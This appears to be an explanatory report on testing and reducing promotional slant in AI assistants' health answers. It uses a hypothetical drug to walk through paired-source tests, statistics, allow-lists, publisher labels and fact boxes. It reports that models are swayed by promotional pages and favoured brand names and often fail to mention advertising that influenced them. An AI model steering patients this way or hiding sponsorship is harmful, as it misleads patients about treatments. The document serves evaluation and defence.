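Advertising law doesn't regulate most assistants' answers, so finding and reducing promotional slant falls mainly to developers, their hospital and corporate customers, and outside researchers. The most direct way to find it is a paired-source test, in which testers ask an assistant the same question with a promotional source and with a neutral one, then measure how the answers differ.

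### The paired-source test

A team testing an assistant on Tavorel and other drugs could proceed like this:

1. Write the questions before seeing any answers. Some should name the drug, and others only the condition.
2. Prepare a promotional and a neutral source for each question. Both should draw on the same trials and have about the same length and format.
3. Give the model one of the two sources, always in the same position in the prompt. Keep everything else the same, including the model version, the instructions and any other passages.
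4. Repeat each question with each source, in a new conversation every time, because a model's answers vary from run to run.
5. Record whether each answer discloses a sponsor. Then remove anything that identifies the source, shuffle the answers and score the rest.

The wording of the questions can greatly change the result. When Wong and colleagues searched for 13 disputed diagnoses by name, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity always mentioned the dispute. When they searched for the symptoms instead, Google mentioned it in 56% of answers and Perplexity in 69%. A test with only one wording per question could miss a problem like this.

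For Tavorel, the scoring sheet might look like this:

| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Product chosen | The answer recommends Tavorel, the older drug or neither |
| Harms stated | It mentions serious bleeding |
| Absolute figures given | It gives heart attack rates with and without the drug (3 and 4 in 100) |
| Alternatives named | It mentions the older drug, or taking nothing |
| Sponsor disclosed | It tells the patient that Tavorel's maker published the source |

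Reporting these measures separately is better than adding them up. A drug maker's page that obeys the fair balance rule might lead an assistant to mention bleeding more often but stop mentioning the older drug, and a total would hide both changes.

AI judges can score thousands of answers, but they disagree with one another about matters such as hidden sponsorship, so people should check a sample. Song, Park and colleagues (2026) provide a good example in *Source Preference in the Wild*, which tested how 12 models choose among products, hotels and research papers from different websites. They removed web addresses and site names before an AI judge assessed how well each item met the user's request. The judge agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

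The test needs more than two versions because swapping a whole source changes both the text and the publisher's name, and a model may respond to either. When Song and colleagues kept the text the same and changed only the website's name, every model chose an item more often under the name of a site it generally preferred. The differences ranged from 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points, although a few of the smallest could be due to chance. To separate these effects, the team would also run the promotional text under a neutral publisher's name and the neutral text under the drug maker's.

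### Seventy runs against ninety-four

Suppose the assistant recommends Tavorel in 70 of 200 runs with the neutral source and 94 of 200 with the promotional one. If every run were independent, the calculation would be:

- Shift: 94/200 − 70/200 = 47% − 35% = 12 percentage points
- Standard error: √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 200 + 0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 200) = 0.049, or 4.9 points
- 95% interval: 12 ± 1.96 × 4.9, or about 2 to 22 points

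The promotional source probably does favour Tavorel, but the shift could be trivial or very large.

The runs are unlikely to be independent, though. Two hundred runs might consist of 20 questions asked ten times each. If a model always recommends Tavorel to a particular patient, asking ten times gives hardly more information than asking once. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against counting repeated answers as separate questions. On one reading test, where many questions concerned the same passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites research that found standard errors in typical model evaluations to be 40% to 60% too small.

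For a single rate, such as the 35%, a formula from survey research gives the size of the problem. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, sets it out:

Design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the number of runs per question, and ρ measures how similar the answers to the same question are, with 1 meaning identical. If n is 10 and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and 200 runs contain about as much information as 36 independent ones (200 ÷ 5.5).

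The simplest correction when comparing two sources is to calculate one difference per question and treat those differences as the data. Suppose the promotional source changed nothing for 17 of the 20 questions but raised recommendations of Tavorel from one run in ten to nine in ten for each of the other three. That adds 24 recommendations, so the totals are still 70 and 94. The 20 differences average 12 points, with a standard deviation of 29.3. Their standard error is 29.3 ÷ √20, or 6.6 points, and with only 20 questions the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.09. The interval is now about −2 to 26 points.

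This team has good evidence that promotional sources shift the answers to those three questions, since a change from one in ten to nine in ten is hard to explain by chance. But it can't be confident that they shift answers in general. It should examine the three questions individually, because an average could easily hide the shifts.

Asking more questions helps more than repeating the same ones. In Miller's example, asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, asking it four times reduces it by half, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. If the differences stayed as spread out as they are here, narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take about 130 questions. Miller also advises against lowering the model's randomness setting to get steadier answers, because this can change the behaviour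 being tested.

Questions about the same drug are also related, so the analysis should group them by drug. *evalci* (2026) describes software that does this by repeatedly resampling whole groups instead of single answers. According to *GYROval*, such corrections tend to understate uncertainty with fewer than about 50 groups, so a test of 20 drugs is best treated as a pilot.

Two precautions from *A Calibrated Instrument* would also help. One is to compare two sets of answers based on the same neutral source, which should show no shift. The other is to decide beforehand how large a shift is tolerable, perhaps 3 points, and to pass the assistant only if the whole uncertainty interval falls within that limit. Otherwise a developer could run a very small test, find no statistically significant shift and advertise the assistant as unbiased.

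### What health benchmarks score

All 400 answers in this example could be medically acceptable and match their sources exactly. An accuracy score or citation check would miss the shift, because neither compares each answer with the one the same patient would have received if the assistant had used a different source.

Most current health benchmarks also do not measure promotional slant. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of thousands of medical conversations, is one of the more detailed. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and a reviewer or a model marks whether the answer meets it (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). The criteria fall under five headings: accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, quality of communication and following instructions (*Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support*, 2026). The conversational part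 of *PatientAgentBench* (2026) covers clarity, length and neutral tone, but an answer's tone fails if it is judgmental about the patient's choices, not if it is promotional. *MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026) compares long medical answers on usefulness, readability, knowledge and reasoning.

An answer based on the copywriter's passage about Tavorel could lose points for completeness, but only if whoever wrote that conversation's criteria had thought of the older drug.

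Developers could adapt HealthBench fairly easily by running the same conversations with each kind of source and comparing the scores. Finding suitable pairs of sources is harder. Two public collections from 2020 and 2021 pair health questions with helpful and harmful documents, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) uses them to test how models handle bad evidence. But human assessors sorted these documents partly by whether they were correct. A page can be entirely correct and still promotional, so a test of slant needs new pairs.

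### Lists of permitted sources

An operator can limit retrieval to publishers it has approved. This filters sources before the model receives any text, so it doesn't depend on the model recognising promotional content. The stem cell audit suggests this is practical, because two of the six chatbots answered with hardly any links to sellers.

Grounding a model in a medical collection instead of the open web seems to either improve accuracy or leave it about the same. Li and Zhu found that GPT-3.5 answered 68.5% of a set of biomedical research questions correctly with a medical collection and 60.2% with the open web. On medical exam questions, the two were about equal (67.0% and 66.3%). GPT-3.5 is an old model, and these tests didn't measure whether the answers were balanced.

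Approving whole publishers is crude because a hospital's website may contain both a careful page about a disease and an advertisement for the hospital's scanner. Approving individual pages would solve this, but someone has to read them and check them again when they change. A stricter list of approved sources also leaves more questions unanswered, especially about rare diseases and new drugs.

### Telling the model who published a passage

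Labelling each passage with its publisher takes almost no effort and excludes no information, but the evidence is mixed on whether models use the labels well.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models numerical questions, then told them that a named news outlet had given a different answer. The models should have revised their answers more for reliable outlets, but in comparisons between a more reliable outlet and a less reliable one, they did so only 51% or 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Newer and larger models did no better. An outlet's popularity influenced the models' revisions about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small.

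Asking the models to rate the outlet's reliability first helped a little. Their ratings correlated moderately with expert ratings (0.41), so the models had some relevant information that they weren't fully using.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reports more encouraging results from giving 13 open models two conflicting claims side by side. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. Labels may work better when the model can compare two sources and the label gives the type of publisher, not just a name. If so, "published by the drug's manufacturer" would be more useful than the company's name, particularly beside a passage labelled "government agency".

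However, repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference for the more credible one. Drug makers' claims often appear on many websites, so an assistant that retrieved five versions of the same press release could favour it over one page from a regulator. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% with further training. An operator could also remove near-duplicates or limit how many passages come from one original source.

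Labels can also lead models to give a famous name too much weight. Song and colleagues tested models on pairs of items in which one met fewer of the user's requirements. Models usually chose the worse item (68% of the time in the typical case) when it came from a site they favoured and the better one came from a site they avoided. They almost never chose it when the sites were swapped. Labelling a page with a well-known drug company's name might therefore make a model trust the page more rather than less.

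*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that instructing models to ignore a source's name is largely ineffective. It also warns about impersonation, because models tend to treat similar-looking names as the same source. The retrieval software should therefore assign source labels from a checked database instead of copying the name the page gives.

### Adding what the seller leaves out

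Even if a model discounts the claims on a drug maker's page, its answer may still lack what the page omits. An operator could have the software retrieve the drug's official label and an independent review whenever it retrieves a seller's page. The label would supply the harms and the review the alternatives.

Part of this is easy to automate in the United States. Wang and colleagues note that official labels follow a standard format of 17 sections, with trial results in section 14 and safety information elsewhere. Software could fetch the same sections for every drug. This would also supply warnings that retrieval misses when they appear at the bottom of a web page. However, the label often gives too little information to judge the size of a drug's benefit.

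No published experiment appears to have tested this combination on patients' questions. The closest support comes from shopping tests by Song and colleagues. When a product page gave no price, models sometimes assumed that a favoured retailer would be cheap. Adding the same price to both products reduced the preference for the favoured retailer in all five models tested, by between 2.8 and 28.3 percentage points. Models may similarly rely less on a drug's reputation when they are given the figures.

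The extra documents make answers slower and more expensive, and irrelevant passages can distract the model. Short extracts are probably better than whole documents, but someone has to check that the extracts don't omit the older drug again.

### Fixed formats and the drug facts box

An operator can also decide what every answer about a treatment must contain. The best-tested format is the drug facts box, a one-page table that gives a drug's benefits and harms in numbers. The American physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin developed it.

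In 2009 Schwartz, Woloshin and their colleague Gilbert Welch published two trials of the facts box in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to HCPLive, participants saw the same drug advertisements, but some participants saw a facts box in place of the brief summary of risks. Dartmouth Medicine's *Web Extras* shows boxes that use real data under invented drug names, Maxtor for a heartburn drug and Concor for a cholesterol drug.

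Woloshin told WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?* that 68% of people who saw the box chose the objectively better drug. Most people who got the standard information chose the worse one. Dartmouth Medicine reports that people who saw the boxes also understood the drugs' benefits much better. This is strong evidence for giving patients numbers. The participants had also seen the advertisements, much like a patient who asks an assistant about a commercial.

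The trials can't show how much of the improvement came from the table itself, because the standard summary didn't contain the figures for benefit. A later British experiment gave 2,305 people the same information, either as a table or as text. The table improved understanding somewhat but didn't change which treatment people chose. So for an assistant, including the figures probably matters more than putting them in a table.

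Other evidence on fact boxes is more limited. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* mentions a German guideline whose authors found only two small trials of fact boxes, so they made no clear recommendation. *Alternative package leaflets improve people's understanding of drug side effects* tested the box against standard package leaflets and found the improvement its title describes.

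For Tavorel, the table might look like this:

| Out of 100 people over five years | No treatment | Tavorel | Older drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a heart attack | 4 | 3 | About 3 |
| Have serious bleeding | 1 | 2 | No figure found |

The column for the older drug is the important addition because the original box usually describes only one drug. Showing that a figure is missing is also useful. Wang and colleagues suggest that visible gaps could make information seem more trustworthy, and a patient who notices the missing figure knows what to ask a pharmacist.

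But a language model might fill a gap with a plausible, made-up number. The operator could require a source for every figure and have separate software check it, or have experts prepare the tables in advance, as the researchers did for their trials. Preparing tables for every drug and every kind of patient would be a lot of work. A fixed format also suits only some questions, and a patient asking whether to take Tavorel with food doesn't need a table.

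A fixed format complements an instruction to look for spin because it shows which facts are missing. It also helps patients who wouldn't think to ask for a table or for a column about a drug they have never heard of.

### Disclosure and separation

An assistant could tell the patient, "This answer relies on a page published by Tavorel's maker." People seem to care about where answers come from. Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 American users of language models. Most agreed that a model should give more weight to reliable sources and said they would trust it less if it didn't.

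Disclosure alone probably changes few decisions. In the experiment with sponsored books, a warning and visible labels had no clear effect on how many people chose those books. Showing people the rates of harm may do more. Wang and colleagues describe research with mock drug advertisements that prominently displayed the rates of severe side effects. People who saw these rates thought the drug riskier and less effective, and were less likely to want to ask a doctor about it.

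The software should add advertising disclosures rather than rely on the model to do so, because models often fail to mention an advertisement that has influenced them. Wu and Bao (2025) propose in *Advertising in AI systems* that systems keep a record linking each part of an answer to the sources that contributed to it. The record would also help regulators, but it is hard to produce when a sentence combines several passages with something the model learned in training.

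Keeping advertisements out of the prompt avoids much of this difficulty, because an advertisement the model never receives can't change that answer. The operator gives up some revenue, since an advertiser would presumably pay more for a recommendation than for an advertisement shown beside the answer. The operator also has to keep advertisements out of later training. Wu and Bao point out that if users rate answers containing sponsored text and developers train on those ratings, the model could keep favouring the product without any record that someone had paid for it.

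For systems that put advertisements in the prompt, Wu and Bao would require answers to stay nearly as useful as they would be without the advertisements. If the operator measured usefulness only by medical accuracy, a system could meet this requirement while still steering patients from one acceptable drug to another. Adding the paired-source measures would reveal that steering.

Separation does nothing about promotional pages that the assistant finds by searching, so it complements a source list and can't replace one.

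### Objections to excluding makers' pages

A drug's maker often knows more about the drug than anyone else because it ran the trials and, if the drug comes in an injector pen, designed the pen. An assistant that refused to use the maker's instructions could give a patient worse advice on how to inject a dose.

This is a good argument against excluding everything a company writes, but a weaker one for using its marketing. An assistant that uses the official label already has the company's information on doses, and it could also use the maker's instructions for devices. The operator could permit these documents for questions about how to use a drug and require independent sources for questions about whether to use it. Some questions involve both, such as "How much Tavorel do I need to prevent a heart attack?", and requiring independent sources seems safer for those.

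An assistant limited to reviews would have nothing to tell a patient who asks about a drug too new to have been independently reviewed. Agencies that assess new drugs for health systems increasingly publish reviews soon after approval, but Wang and colleagues note that these reviews rely largely on the evidence the regulator used. An early review can add a comparison with older drugs, though often only by combining separate trials under strong assumptions.

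The assistant could use the official label in the meantime and tell the patient that no independent comparison exists yet. Past approvals give some support for this caution. Wang and colleagues report that later trials showed the drug didn't work for about a quarter of the cancer uses to which the FDA gave accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, stayed on the American market from 2011 to 2023, when the FDA withdrew approval because the follow-up trial had found no meaningful benefit. An assistant that relied on the maker's page during those years would have given patients wrong information, even though the page was up to date.

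The objection to permitted lists that seems hardest to answer is that whoever draws up a widely used list decides which publishers millions of patients will read. Ten organisations already supplied 52.8% of the health citations that Jacques and colleagues collected from ChatGPT, and a short list could concentrate them further. A small charity with the best page on a rare disease might never get on the list. The company running the assistant could also sell places on it. Wu and Bao call this "paid visibility" and note that a system built to favour paying publishers could also promote a political agenda.

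A list of permitted sources could also affect future models. In training experiments by Song and colleagues, one of two invented retailers had the better product in 80% of the examples. After training, the models chose that retailer's product 70% to 75% of the time even when both products were equally good. A model trained on answers from such a list might learn to favor the listed sources regardless of what their pages contain.

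An assistant without a list of approved sources still ranks sources, usually by rules that nobody outside the company can inspect. A published list that gave reasons for each decision and allowed appeals would at least let a rejected charity find out why. The people who maintain the list shouldn't also sell advertising. They could admit pages based on their content, such as absolute figures and a comparison with other treatments, rather than on how well known the publisher is.
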